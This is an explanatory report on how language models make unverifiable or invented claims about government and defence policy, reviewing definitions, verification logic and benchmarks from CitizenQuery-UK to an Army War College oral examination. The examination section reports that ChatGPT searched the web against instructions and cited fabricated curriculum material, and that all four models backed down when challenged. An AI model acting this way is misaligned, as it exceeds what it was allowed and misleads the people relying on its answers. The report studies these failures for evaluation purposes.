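# Plausible but Unverifiable Claims About Government and Defence Policy in Language Model Outputs

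## What is an unverifiable policy claim?

Strictly, an unverifiable policy claim is a claim about government policy that the records available to the reader neither support nor contradict. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes make such claims when they answer questions about what governments do. Some of the programmes, agencies, decisions and official documents in their answers do not exist, and others existed once but have since closed or changed their names. In ordinary use, "unverifiable claim" covers all of these cases, and so does "hallucination", which is one reason why measurements of the problem are hard to compare.

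A language model produces text one small piece at a time. It uses the words so far to calculate how likely each possible next piece is, then software picks one, adds it, and repeats the process. The model learns these likelihoods from its training corpus, a body of text that developers take mostly from the web. Training produces a very large set of numbers but no index of documents, so the basic process does not include looking up a programme in a register before naming it. Many systems now add retrieval, in which software responds to a question by fetching documents and putting passages from them into the model's input. The output can then also go wrong by going beyond those documents. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for models in the German public sector, distinguishes this error from conflict with facts about the world, and considers it often the more pressing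 problem for officials, who mostly work from given papers. Retrieval makes grounding possible, which means tying each claim to a specific source that supports it, but does not guarantee it.

A hallucination is model output stated as fact that is false or unsupported by the evidence a checker compares it with. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) uses much the same definition. A fabrication is a hallucination that names something that does not exist, such as a programme, agency or study. For policy, the most important evidence is the authoritative record, the official text that settles what a government has decided. This can be a statute, gazette, directive, budget document or an agency's own page.

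In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) leave out the "no support" half of the definition. They count an output as hallucinated only if at least one claim in it is false against a stated reference, and they would label a claim that nobody can evaluate "unknown". This is reasonable because an untraceable budget figure may be correct. But an official cannot use that figure in a briefing until somebody traces it, so the wider definition is more useful for that purpose, provided that any count keeps false claims separate from unsupported ones.

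### Five cases that are easy to confuse

Calling a programme a fabrication requires evidence that it never existed. *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (Mishra, Asai and colleagues, 2024) labels a statement "invented" only if a checker can show that its central subject does not exist, and "unverifiable" if there is no evidence on the web either way. Other classifications blur this distinction. *HAD* (2025), a project that trains models to detect hallucinations, places "fabricated entity" under a heading it defines as unverifiable information. This groups agencies that checkers have shown not to exist with agencies whose existence they could not determine.

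A more ordinary mistake is to name a real programme but give the wrong year, minister or sum. Mishra and colleagues use the example of a sentence that gives the footballer Lionel Messi's birthday as 12 June instead of 24 June, which can be fixed by changing the date. One good reference is usually enough to catch such an error. Mishra and colleagues argue that an invented name takes more work to catch because a checker has to look in several places before concluding that it doesn't exist.

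Some claims describe real programmes that have since ended or been renamed. Britain's Department for International Development existed from 1997 to 2020, when the government merged it into the Foreign Office. An answer that presents it as the current aid ministry is false now but was true for more than twenty years. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) would not call this a hallucination. Their benchmark, *HalluLens*, defines hallucination as inconsistency with the training corpus or the user's input, so a model whose corpus stops in September 2023 may name Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics and be merely out of date. Measured against the present-day record, the same answer is wrong. Both positions are coherent, but they give different counts for the same answers. Official lists record such changes. For example, an appendix to the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *United States Government Manual*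 (2006) lists the federal executive agencies that the government has terminated, transferred or renamed since 4 March 1933.

A true claim can also come with a false source, such as a correct budget figure attributed to an audit report that does not exist or that concerns another scheme. Citation existence is whether the cited document is real, and citation support is whether it contains the claim. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) test support by asking whether a reader would agree to the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source and s is the statement. They deliberately leave aside whether s is true, so a false statement can pass the test if the source is wrong, and a true statement can fail it.

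Finally, some claims cannot be settled from the public record. Mishra and colleagues give the example of a sentence about Messi singing to his family in his free time. Many claims about government are similar, such as those about what a minister argued in a private meeting, a target that a department set but never published, or anything kept out of public files for secrecy. Nobody has shown these claims to be false, but the model may have had no basis for them.

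### What a check can return

The usual method for checking such material has three possible outcomes: supported, contradicted and not found. *FEVER* (2018), an early and influential collection of claims for testing automatic fact-checkers, had its annotators mark each claim as supported, refuted, or lacking enough information. The third label meant that nothing in Wikipedia could decide the claim. It therefore depended on Wikipedia's coverage as well as the claim itself, and to some extent on the annotators' time, since the guidance was to spend no more than two or three minutes on each claim.

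A claim that is missing from a record may still be true, because most records are incomplete. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, explain that under a closed-world assumption anything missing from the record is false, while under an open-world assumption its truth is unknown. If a database lists Marie Curie only as a Polish citizen, a query about whether she was Australian returns "no" in a closed-world system and "unknown" in an open-world one. The closed-world assumption is reasonable for a company's list of its own employees, but not for most data collected from the web, where sources have gaps, some documents exist only on paper, and software misses part of what it processes. A record can also be complete in one respect and incomplete in another, so the closed-world assumption has to be justified for each kind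 of claim.

In government, whether a missing entry shows that something does not exist depends on the list. A country's list of ministries is short and close to complete, so a ministry missing from it almost certainly does not exist. Lists of programmes are less complete. Congress has required the White House budget office to keep an inventory of all federal programmes under provisions that date back to 2011. According to GAO's *Federal Programs* (2026), a report by the congressional audit office, the January 2025 version listed 2,623 programmes and left out defence, foreign assistance and regulatory programmes, among others. The listed programmes accounted for about 61 percent of federal obligations in fiscal year 2024. Some were inactive, so an entry does not prove that a programme is still running. Agencies are also hard to count. Government Executive's *How Big is Government?* (2013)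 quotes the compilers of an official sourcebook as saying "there is no authoritative list of government agencies".

A failed search is still evidence, and its strength depends on how complete the record is. Let p be the probability, before any search, that a programme exists, and let r be the share of real programmes that the record contains. If the record lists only real programmes and the search misses nothing in it, the probability that the programme exists after a search finds nothing is

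p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)].

Suppose a programme is as likely to be real as invented, and then a search of a record fails to find it. If the record holds 95 percent of real programmes, the probability that this one is real drops to about 5 percent. If the record holds only 60 percent, the probability is still about 29 percent. A careful person might reasonably treat the programme as invented in the first case, but it would be rash to do so in the second. These shares are illustrations, not estimates for any government.

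Some researchers score an empty search as a refutation. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) uses "refute" both for claims that the evidence contradicts and for claims that a thorough search fails to substantiate. This rule works for deciding which claims to accept, and it may suit scientific claims, where the burden of proof lies with whoever makes them. But if it were used to decide what exists, it would wrongly rule out many real but obscure government schemes. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), who generated the encyclopedia *LLMpedia* entirely from models' stored knowledge, separate contradicted claims from claims without evidence because the two point to different problems.

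Whether a claim can be verified therefore depends on the evidence available to the person checking it. Saeed and Razniewski checked claims against Wikipedia and a list of 133 vetted domains, including government sites, which covered subjects that Wikipedia omits. A claim about one of those subjects can't be checked with Wikipedia alone but may be easy to check with the vetted domains. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of hallucination benchmarks, generalises the point by treating hallucination as a property of the input, output, available evidence and unit of checking together, not of the model alone. It also attaches a date to the evidence about the world, which is essential for policy claims.

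### One sentence taken apart

The following sentence is invented for illustration, and everything in it except the ministry is made up:

*In April 2019 the UK Ministry of Defence launched the Harbour Readiness Skills Programme with a budget of £85 million, and an independent evaluation in 2022 found that it had halved repair delays.*

This sentence contains several statements that could be true or false separately, so a single verdict on it would be of little use. The remedy is to split it into atomic claims, the smallest parts that a checker can test on their own. *FActScore* (2023) popularised this unit, and checks whether a given source supports each claim rather than whether the claim is true in an absolute sense. *CREDENCE* (2026) lists four requirements for a good split: one checkable assertion in each claim, full coverage of the original sentence, no lost names, and no near-duplicates.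 Each claim should also make sense alone, because a checker cannot test "It had a budget of £85 million" without knowing what "it" is.

| Atomic claim | Record that would settle it | If a search finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The UK has a Ministry of Defence | The government's list of departments | False, since the list is close to complete |
| A Harbour Readiness Skills Programme existed | A ministry announcement, a statement to Parliament, the ministry's annual report | Doubtful but open; small schemes may appear in none of these |
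| The Ministry of Defence launched it | The same documents | Open; another body may have run it |
| The launch was in April 2019 | The dated announcement | Open |
| Its budget was £85 million | Spending plans put to Parliament, the ministry's accounts, a business case | Open; the sum may sit inside a larger budget line |
| Somebody evaluated it in 2022 | The UK's Evaluation Registry, or the report itself | Doubtful but open |
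| The evaluators were independent | The report's statement of who wrote and paid for it | Open |
| The evaluation found that repair delays had halved | The findings in the report | Open until somebody obtains the report |

The evaluation example shows how much verification depends on knowing the record. The UK government opened its evaluation registry to the public on 31 March 2025, as the Civil Service announced in *Public Launch of the Evaluation Registry* (2025). The Evaluation Task Force, the joint Cabinet Office and Treasury team that runs it, says all planned, live and completed government evaluations should be registered there, and counted over 1,750 entries in June 2025. The registry may still be incomplete, and a 2022 report predates the public site, so an empty search is evidence against the claim but doesn't disprove it. The last row also concerns only what the evaluation found,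 and the evaluators could have been mistaken about whether repair delays halved.

Most of the other rows depend on the programme's existence. If there was no such programme, it had no launch date and no budget, and a checker has to decide whether the sentence contains one error or several. The literature has no settled answer. In an example from Liu and colleagues about Freedonia, a fictional country, a claim about its capital is false because the supplied document rules it out, while a claim about its population is unknown. The convention for judging the sentence as a whole is clearer. In *FEVEROUS* (2021), a successor to *FEVER*, a claim is supported only if evidence verifies every part, and it is refuted if any part is refuted.

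Splitting can miss errors that come from combining facts about different people or things. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a biography that mixes facts about two men called Dick Hanley, a football coach and a swimmer. Each fact is true of one of them, so each can pass its own check, even though the biography as a whole matches no real person. Many government schemes have similar names, so an answer that takes its launch date from one skills programme and its budget from another could pass every row of the table unless the checker makes sure that all the records concern the same scheme.

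Sentences like this one persuade partly because official names follow a pattern. Many join a worthy aim to a word such as "programme", "fund", "initiative" or "strategy", and a system built to continue text in likely ways will produce such names whether or not the scheme exists. As Alansari and Luqman point out, older language models often wrote obvious nonsense when they made errors, whereas current ones make errors in fluent prose. Cossio (2025) adds in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* that invented content frequently comes without any sign that it is invented. Exact dates and sums probably make the sentences more persuasive too, because in a human author's work they usually mean that somebody looked them up. The US government has yet to finish a list of its own programmes, so hardly any reader could spot a false name from memory.

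## How often do models get government policy and services wrong?

The error rate depends mostly on what the question asks for and how researchers grade the answer. In a 2025 test, the best models answered more than 90 percent of multiple-choice questions about British health guidance correctly. Other models from 2024 and 2025 got little more than half right when the questions asked for dates and terms from US federal policies. Tests like these measure wrong or unsupported answers but do not count fabrications separately, so they do not show how often models invent programmes, bills or agencies.

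### Questions that citizens ask

The test closest to everyday use is CitizenQuery-UK, which researchers from the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, built with partners in the United States. It came out in February 2026, shortly after the UK government announced partnerships with Meta and Anthropic to develop AI assistants for public services (Computer Weekly, *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*). Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026, *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*) collected 2,781 pages from gov.uk, the UK government's website, and had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, write questions in the style of posts on public forums such as Reddit. Each question has an imagined asker, with an age, region and income, and a reference answer that the model had to base only on the text of the page. The result was 22,066 question-and-answer pairs on subjects from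 benefits to driving tests.

The team asked seven models 7,355 of these questions and four ChatGPT models a sample of 500. The models answered from what they had learned in training. A small classifier first removed abstentions. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, then split each remaining answer into atomic claims and judged whether the facts in the reference answer supported each one.

Let K be the number of facts in the reference answer, N the number of claims in the model's answer, and S the number of those claims that the judge accepts as supported. Then

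precision = S / N

recall = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose the reference contains 12 facts. An answer with 16 claims, 12 of them supported, has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 1 and an F1@K of about 0.86. A shorter answer with 8 claims, 6 of them supported, has the same precision, but its recall is only 0.5 and its F1@K is 0.60. An answer can therefore score lower for saying too little as well as for making unsupported claims.

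The name "recall" is slightly misleading because S counts claims in the model's answer rather than the reference facts it covers. An answer that repeated one correct fact 12 times would score a perfect 1 against a 12-fact reference if the splitting step kept all the repeats. Majithia and colleagues chose the measure partly to discourage repetition and excessive length, but the formula penalises extra claims only if the judge rejects them.

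The table gives their results for models that saw no example answers beforehand.

| Model | Mean F1@K | Median F1@K | Abstention | Claims beyond the reference, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.38% | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.16% | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (also the judge) | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.71% | 8.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.00% | 6.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.80% | 5.4 |
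| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.20% | 14.2 |
| ChatGPT o3 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.20% | 14.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.22% | 11.8 |
| ChatGPT 4.1 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.60% | 7.5 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.40% | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1.37% | 5.7 |

F1@K penalises both unsupported and missing claims, so a score of 0.87 does not mean that 13 percent of the claims were false. The gap between means and medians is more informative. Half of ChatGPT 5.2's answers scored above 0.95, but its mean was 0.81, so a minority of its answers must have scored very badly. All 11 models show this pattern to some degree. A run of good answers therefore gives a member of the public little warning of a bad one.

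The ranking deserves less weight because Llama 3.1 8B, which came third, also judged the answers, and Majithia and colleagues acknowledge that it may have favoured its own. The order also depends on the choice of average, since three of the four ChatGPT models had higher medians than every other model in the table but lower means than five of them.

### What the extra claims do to the score

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest mean score and also added the most claims, with nearly 17 more per answer than the reference. These results are hard to reconcile if the judge followed its instructions to accept a claim only if the reference answer substantiated it.

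Recall cannot exceed 1, so an F1@K score of F requires a precision of at least F / (2 − F). For Claude's mean score of 0.87, that is about 0.77, so the judge accepted at least 77 percent of its claims on average. Majithia and colleagues report that the average reference answer is 499 characters long, or roughly 80 words, but not how many facts it contains. One of their published examples, about booking a driving theory test, is almost exactly that length and splits into about a dozen facts. For a reference like that, a typical Claude answer would contain about 29 claims, and the judge would have accepted at least 22 of them based on 12 facts. If each fact could support only one claim, the precision could not be above 0.41 and the F1@K could not be above 0.59.

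Some of the surplus may be harmless, because one fact can support several narrower claims. Majithia and colleagues also found that the longest answers contained tables and repeated or loosely related information. However, their human reviewers found that the split claims in each list rarely overlapped, so repetition is a weak explanation for so large a surplus. The judge probably also accepted claims that sounded right but had no basis in the reference. The team compared 100 outputs from different stages of the process with human judgement and reported only minor disagreement about support. They did not publish a separate error rate for the judge on very long answers, where support would be hardest to judge.

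Many of the additions may well be true, since a gov.uk page usually says more than fits into 80 words. But they can't be verified against the reference answer alone, so the score doesn't measure how many are correct. A fabrication would also barely change the score. If Claude added a nonexistent grant to an otherwise sound answer of 29 claims, its precision would fall by about 0.03, or not at all if the judge accepted the grant as plausible. Finding such an error would require checking the additions against all of gov.uk and treating named schemes as a separate category.

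When given three example answers, six of the 11 models made fewer claims, but five of those six scored lower than before. Scores with the examples ranged from 0.75 to 0.86, similar to the range without them.

### What the low abstention rates mean

The Open Data Institute summarises the abstention results as "AI is not brave enough to say 'I don't know'". Without examples in the prompt, no model abstained on more than 1.37 percent of questions. The true rates may be lower, because the classifier wrongly flagged about 0.67 percent of valid answers as abstentions. Only Kimi K2's rate was clearly above that error rate.

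These figures need careful interpretation because every question in the set has an answer. The model that wrote the questions worked from pages containing the answers and was instructed to ask only about definite information. A perfectly informed model would therefore never have abstained. The models also answered the questions on which they scored very badly, which should worry users. But the test cannot show whether a model would recognise that a scheme does not exist, because it includes no deliberately invented schemes. The classifier would also have captured that behaviour poorly, since it counts a reply that corrects a mistaken premise without answering as an abstention, just like a refusal.

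The reference answers have weaknesses too. Three people reviewed a sample of 100 pairs, and a language model wrote the rest without individual checking. According to one published example, on help from the tax authority with an employee's refund, payment usually takes up to three weeks "but it can take up to 10 days" if the applicant gives bank details. An answer that stated the rule clearly might lose marks against a reference like this. Guidance also changes, so the judge could reject a correct answer from a model with newer information than the reference. Majithia and colleagues plan regular updates for this reason.

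### Choosing an answer and writing one

The UK Health Security Agency, which is responsible for protecting public health in England, has tested models on official health guidance in two formats. *Healthy LLMs?* (Harris, Grayson and colleagues, 2025) used 8,090 multiple-choice questions drawn from 687 government documents on subjects such as vaccination, radiation and food safety. Each question had one correct option and six wrong ones, and the models could not search the web. GPT-4.5 got 92.5 percent right on the full set, and GPT-4.1 and o1 also scored above 90 percent on a smaller reviewed set. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, got 47.6 percent right, compared with about 14 percent for random guessing.

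For comparison, five people without public health training answered 600 of the questions using ordinary search engines, with advice to spend no more than two minutes on each. They scored 88 percent. The best models were therefore slightly more accurate than non-experts searching quickly, though Harris and colleagues point out that the agency's own experts, working without a time limit, would do considerably better. About 5.5 percent of the questions were ambiguous or invalid, so the researchers put the highest achievable score at about 97 percent.

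They then removed the options from the reviewed set of 760 questions and let the models write their own answers. No model scored above 75 percent. Another model, GPT-4o Mini, judged whether each reply was consistent with the source text and the correct option, so some of the drop may reflect its marking. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat multiple-choice scores as a measure of how chatbots perform. A model that writes freely has to produce the answer itself instead of picking it from a list with six wrong options, and it can name a body or rule that would not have been on the list.

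Scores also varied with the subject and audience of the guidance. GPT-4.5 scored 96.1 percent on guidance for the general public and 91.5 percent on guidance for clinicians. A likely reason is that public advice appears in many places on the web and often agrees with common sense, while clinical instructions contain more details that a model cannot infer.

### Remembering the details of a policy

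In *PolicyLLM*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built about 21,000 questions from Chinese policies and the websites of 12 US federal departments. The easiest level in principle is memorisation, which requires a model to recall a date, a term or the organisation responsible. One question asks when the civil nuclear cooperation agreement between the United States and the Philippines entered into force, and another asks which department contains a particular mental health agency.

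Eleven models scored between 46 and 59 percent on the US memorisation questions and between 42 and 62 percent on the Chinese ones. These questions were all multiple-choice or true-or-false, so guessing alone would have earned a substantial share of the marks. The same models scored between 66 and 77 percent on US questions that asked them to apply a policy to a case, such as calculating a local government's share of a project's cost. Bao and colleagues suggest that the training that follows pretraining improves reasoning more than exact recall. An answer can therefore explain a programme's logic well but give the wrong start date.

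Part of the gap between these scores and the British health results comes from how Bao and colleagues made the wrong options. They gave several language models a question, told them that the correct answer was wrong, and asked for another plausible one. The resulting options resemble the answers a model would give if it could not produce the correct one, so models are unusually likely to choose them. When asked which states had previously adopted a certain healthcare policy, one model chose New Mexico instead of California.

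Four outside experts got only 82.3 percent of the memorisation questions right, even though they could consult the policies. They also judged 96.1 percent of a sample of the official answers to be correct, so mistakes in the official answers explain only a small part of the models' errors. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably recall more. The US Department of Defense was not among the 12 departments, so these scores don't directly measure models' accuracy on military policy.

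### Working from an official document

In *MÖVE*, a set of tests for the German public sector, Dalerci and colleagues gave 39 models documents in German and measured faithfulness, the share of claims in each answer that a judge could infer from the documents. Scores ranged from 0.20 for a very small model to 0.83 for Mixtral 8x22B. Models with more than 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, averaged 0.81.

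The legal questions were much harder for the models, whose average faithfulness was 0.54, compared with 0.76 on each of the other two sets of questions. The legal questions came from pages where German ministries answer common questions about three laws, and the models received the full text of the law, which averaged more than 5,000 words. The length of the text was probably one cause of the lower score. Another may be that the ministries' explanations sometimes go beyond the law, so a helpful answer has to include information that isn't in it.

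The judge, again GPT-4o Mini, tended to accept only close matches in wording. It marked down paraphrases and reasonable inferences even when they were correct, so the 46 percent of claims about German law that it rejected were not all false. Dalerci and colleagues therefore treat the scores as a coarse indicator. The judge in CitizenQuery-UK seems to have had the opposite bias and been too lenient. A faithfulness of 0.81 and an F1@K of 0.81 are not comparable, because they measure different things and probably err in different directions.

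Dalerci and colleagues also tested what models remember about politics when given no document. They used the Wahl-O-Mat, an official German website that compares voters' opinions with party positions, and asked the models whether each of 64 parties agreed with, disagreed with or was neutral on proposals from four federal elections. The best models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o Mini, got 67.1 percent of 4,788 positions right. Party positions differ from government policy, but both have published official answers and make plausible guesses easy. Because there are only three possible answers, a model that knows a party's general outlook can do fairly well without knowing its position on the proposal.

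### Finding a dataset that exists

Asking models for government datasets comes closer to testing for fabrication, because their answers can be checked against the official catalogue. In *Open data infrastructure in the age of generative AI*, a lecture at the University of Bristol, Simperl (2026) reports a test on data.europa.eu, the European Union's portal for public data. The test covered about 7,000 datasets and 20,000 queries, which a small language model generated from the datasets' descriptions. Some queries described the data the user wanted, and others only implied a need for it. Simperl concludes that models without retrieval "do not work for real dataset search tasks". Retrieval improved the results when the catalogue's descriptions were good, but Simperl still calls the task an open challenge.

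A model that fails a dataset search may name the wrong dataset, give a general answer that names no dataset, or make one up, and the lecture does not separate these outcomes. It also lists 30.8 percent for GPT-5, 38.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 63.4 percent for DeepSeek 3.1 in another dataset-search comparison. These figures are labelled "evaluation frequency", without a definition, so they should not be quoted as rates of invented datasets.

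Two smaller experiments in the same lecture tested what models retain from government websites. In one, researchers got models to reproduce figures from datasets on data.gov.uk, the British government's data portal, in only 5 of 195 attempts. The models also did poorly on the control datasets, so the method may have been a weak way to draw out what they knew. In the other, researchers made a model "forget" the contents of government websites and then asked it about welfare payments. The original model correctly described how Child Benefit interacts with Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit. The altered model instead described an interaction with the older benefits that Universal Credit had replaced, which would have sounded reasonable to anyone who remembered the old system.

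A model that can search a catalogue has much better grounds for saying that something is missing. The *OGD4All* system lets models search such a catalogue to answer questions about governments' open geographical data. *OGD4All* (2026) tested the search step with 11 models and reports that GPT-4.1 rejected unanswerable questions almost perfectly and found the largest share of the relevant datasets. GPT-4.1 and its smaller version searched more thoroughly than the others, averaging 2.25 queries per question, compared with 1.25 to 1.6. GPT-4o selected fewer irrelevant datasets but missed more relevant ones. The comparison with CitizenQuery-UK is loose because the questions and systems differ, but it suggests that a low abstention rate can change when models have a finite list to check and questions whose correct answer is "no".

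### Factual tests beyond government

Older research on law suggests how poorly models can recall obscure official material. In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Magesh and colleagues asked models specific, checkable questions about randomly chosen US federal court cases. GPT-4 gave false answers to 58 percent of the questions and Llama 2 to 88 percent. Both models are now several generations old, so these rates are out of date. The random sample is still relevant because most court cases, like most government programmes, have little written about them online.

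Newer models do far better than older ones on some factual tests but almost as badly on others. OpenAI has published hallucination rates for seven of its models, including GPT-4o and several versions of GPT-5, with web browsing switched off. The rates range from 0.8 to 37.7 percent across three sets of prompts that call for long answers. Every model did worst on the set based on *FActScore*, which asks for biographies. Describing a particular government programme is more like writing a biography than explaining a general concept, because it also requires many exact details about one subject.

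Hallucination rates are even higher on a harder benchmark. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports average rates of 71.8 percent for GPT-5, 60 percent for Claude Opus and 53.8 percent for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Smaller models did worse, with 85.1 percent for GPT-5 nano and 79.5 percent for Claude Haiku. These rates do not predict how often a model will be wrong about an ordinary benefits question, but they do show that a low rate on familiar material does not guarantee a low rate on questions about a small or specialised scheme. Anyone quoting a hallucination rate therefore needs to say which questions were used to measure it.

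Web search lowered the rates on this benchmark, and letting models reason for longer before answering helped to a limited extent. According to The Decoder, the improvement was limited because models that reasoned more wrote longer, more detailed replies, and each additional claim was another chance to be wrong. This explanation also fits the long answers in CitizenQuery-UK.

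## Do models invent defence programmes and doctrine?

Models sometimes invent defence programmes and doctrine, but none of the main defence tests measures how often. The few documented cases are an invented reference during an oral examination at the US Army War College and a doctrinal term that a model made up during a contractor's demonstration. Larger tests use multiple-choice questions or supplied documents, and their scoring would miss most inventions.

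Few researchers build defence tests for language models. *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the yearly number of benchmarking studies on language models grew from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025. Only about 2 percent concerned defence, and most of those dealt with cyberattacks and biosecurity. These figures are approximate because they come from a simple search of one preprint archive.

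### An oral examination for chatbots

Senior officers at the US Army War College finish their core courses with an oral examination. In *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*, Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton (2026) describe giving this examination to ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2 in February and March 2026. They call the project MilBench, which is also the name of a different test of Army knowledge in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (2024). Three faculty panels questioned the models aloud, choosing two or three questions from the official list of 12 and adding follow-ups. The models had none of the college's syllabuses or readings.

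All four models passed. Claude averaged an A and the other three a B-plus, although at least one of ChatGPT's individual scores was a B-minus, which is below the pass mark. The panels graded how well the models combined ideas from different courses, thought strategically and communicated. They did not grade factual accuracy separately, so a model could make a false statement and still pass.

ChatGPT presented the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS) as a current acquisition process. The Pentagon had used JCIDS to decide what new capabilities its forces needed, but it was out of date by the time of the examination. The answer was a hallucination but not a fabrication, because JCIDS was a real process. Checking a record that gave dates would have corrected it.

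Gemini mixed up two real concepts. When the examiners asked for the Joint Operating Concept and the Army's own operational concept, it gave "multidomain operations" as the joint one instead of the Joint Warfighting Concept. Checking only whether each concept existed would not have caught the error.

ChatGPT also referred to the college's curriculum, although it had been told that it had no access to the course materials. Boyce and colleagues call this reference fabricated but do not quote it. It was a fabrication in the strict sense if ChatGPT named a course or reading that does not exist, but an unsupported citation if ChatGPT attributed an idea to a real course without any basis. ChatGPT also searched the internet in one round despite instructions not to, so its answers are not a clean test of what it had learned in training.

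Claude correctly declined to invent a record of military service, and the examiners rewarded this with high marks for communication. But this is weak evidence of how Claude would respond to a question about an unfamiliar weapons programme, because Claude needed no knowledge of defence to recognise that it had never served in the army.

These errors cannot be turned into a rate because Boyce and colleagues do not report how many factual claims the models made or how many the panels checked. The examiners were listening to live speech, and one of them could barely take notes because ChatGPT got through three questions in less than 20 minutes. They would probably notice an outdated process in their own field more easily than a wrong budget figure, so they may have missed other errors.

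There were only eight examiners, and all of them knew they were grading AI systems. This could have affected their grades more than it affected the factual errors they found, which other people can check. The statistical test behind Claude's lead also treated several scores from the same examiner as independent observations, which probably makes the lead look more certain than it is. Companies have since released newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the errors show what can go wrong but not how often current products make such mistakes.

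The panels also found that all four models tended to back down when challenged. Asking a model whether it is sure of a programme's name is therefore a poor check, since it may withdraw a true claim just because the user questioned it.

### What larger defence tests count

In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models know the legal and ethical rules that bind American forces. They used Claude, GPT and Gemini models to write 519 multiple-choice questions from passages in the Pentagon's law of war manual, a Marine Corps training text on rules of engagement, and the Joint Ethics Regulation. Average accuracy ranged from 81.1 percent for Mistral 7B to 95.4 percent for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, and no model refused more than 1.7 percent of the questions.

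Johns and colleagues write that some models "hallucinate rules or invent constraints when asked to justify actions", but they give no examples and no count. Their scoring could not have produced a count, because it records whether the model chose the correct letter and treats any reply that does not match an option as a refusal. A model that chose correctly and then cited a nonexistent regulation would still get the mark. The answer key may also be out of date in places, because the ethics regulation they used includes amendments only up to 2011.

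Open-ended questions leave more room for invention. For *SALUTE*, Park, In and colleagues (2026) built questions from US military publications and ten years of defence news. GPT-5 got 92.2 percent of the 973 multiple-choice questions right. But on 2,638 questions that it had to answer in its own words, another language model gave it an average grade of 72.9 out of 100 for correctness, which is not the share of answers that were right. GPT-5 also helped filter the questions, which may have favoured it.

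The gap resembles the one in the British health guidance tests, where scores fell once the researchers removed the answer options. However, a model could get a low grade in SALUTE for a vague answer, a wrong date or an invented military exercise, and Park and colleagues do not count these separately. Their material is also public, in English and mostly American, so the scores are weak evidence of how models answer questions about other countries' forces.

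*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tests the most recent models on military planning. Experts wrote ten fictional crises with real countries and geography, each described in ten to twelve documents. Twenty models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, were asked to write a brief of up to 3,000 words setting out the problem for a commander. Another model graded the briefs against 1,257 requirements, and the best system met 62 percent of them.

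When a brief failed a requirement, the reason was omission in 60.2 percent of cases and incorrect or unsupported content in only 1.6 percent. The smaller figure is not a hallucination rate, because it is a share of failed requirements rather than of all the claims in the briefs. The keyword method used to calculate it also left 28 percent of failures unclassified. More importantly, the grader saw the brief and the list of requirements but never the original documents, and so would have had no reason to object to an invented military unit unless it affected something on the list.

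The list included mistakes that a brief should avoid, such as treating an attribution that intelligence officers hold with moderate confidence as a confirmed fact. This is a hallucination by the definition used here, because the documents do not support that certainty. Briefs contained between three and five of the listed mistakes on average, and GPT-6 Astra's had the fewest, at 3.1. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues do not report how many of these were unsupported claims and how many were other errors of judgement, but supplying the documents did not prevent serious mistakes.

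### A system for checking doctrine

*HemingwAI* (Adams and Banerjee, 2026) describes a tool for checking model answers, but does not measure how often models invent things. The tool splits each answer into short claims, searches a set of reference documents for relevant passages, and labels each claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. A second, smaller model then rates the answer for relevance, completeness and subjectivity. In a pilot, staff with military expertise asked the questions, and the reference documents were Army manuals.

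In a live demonstration, a model invented a doctrinal term by expanding the abbreviation PIR as "Productive Intelligence Requirement". The system marked this as a contradiction and linked to the paragraph in the manual that gives the correct term, "Priority Intelligence Requirements". It could do this because the manual defines the abbreviation. The system would normally mark a programme that the manuals do not mention as unverifiable, whether the programme was real or made up.

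In another example, the system verified 18 of the 22 claims in an answer and gave the answer a "confidence score" of 81.8 percent. The score is the share of claims that the reference documents support, not the probability that the answer is correct. So neither HemingwAI nor ARMOR 2025 counts invented programmes.

Adams and Banerjee also tested the system on HaluBench, a public set of about 15,000 question-and-answer pairs that people have labelled for hallucinations. In random samples of 100 pairs, it was 11 to 21 percent better at detecting hallucinations than Llama 3.2 alone. Adams and Banerjee work for ASRC Federal, the contractor that developed the system, and Llama 3.2 dates from 2024, so independent tests against stronger models would be more informative. Tests on military material would be especially useful because HaluBench covers general subjects.

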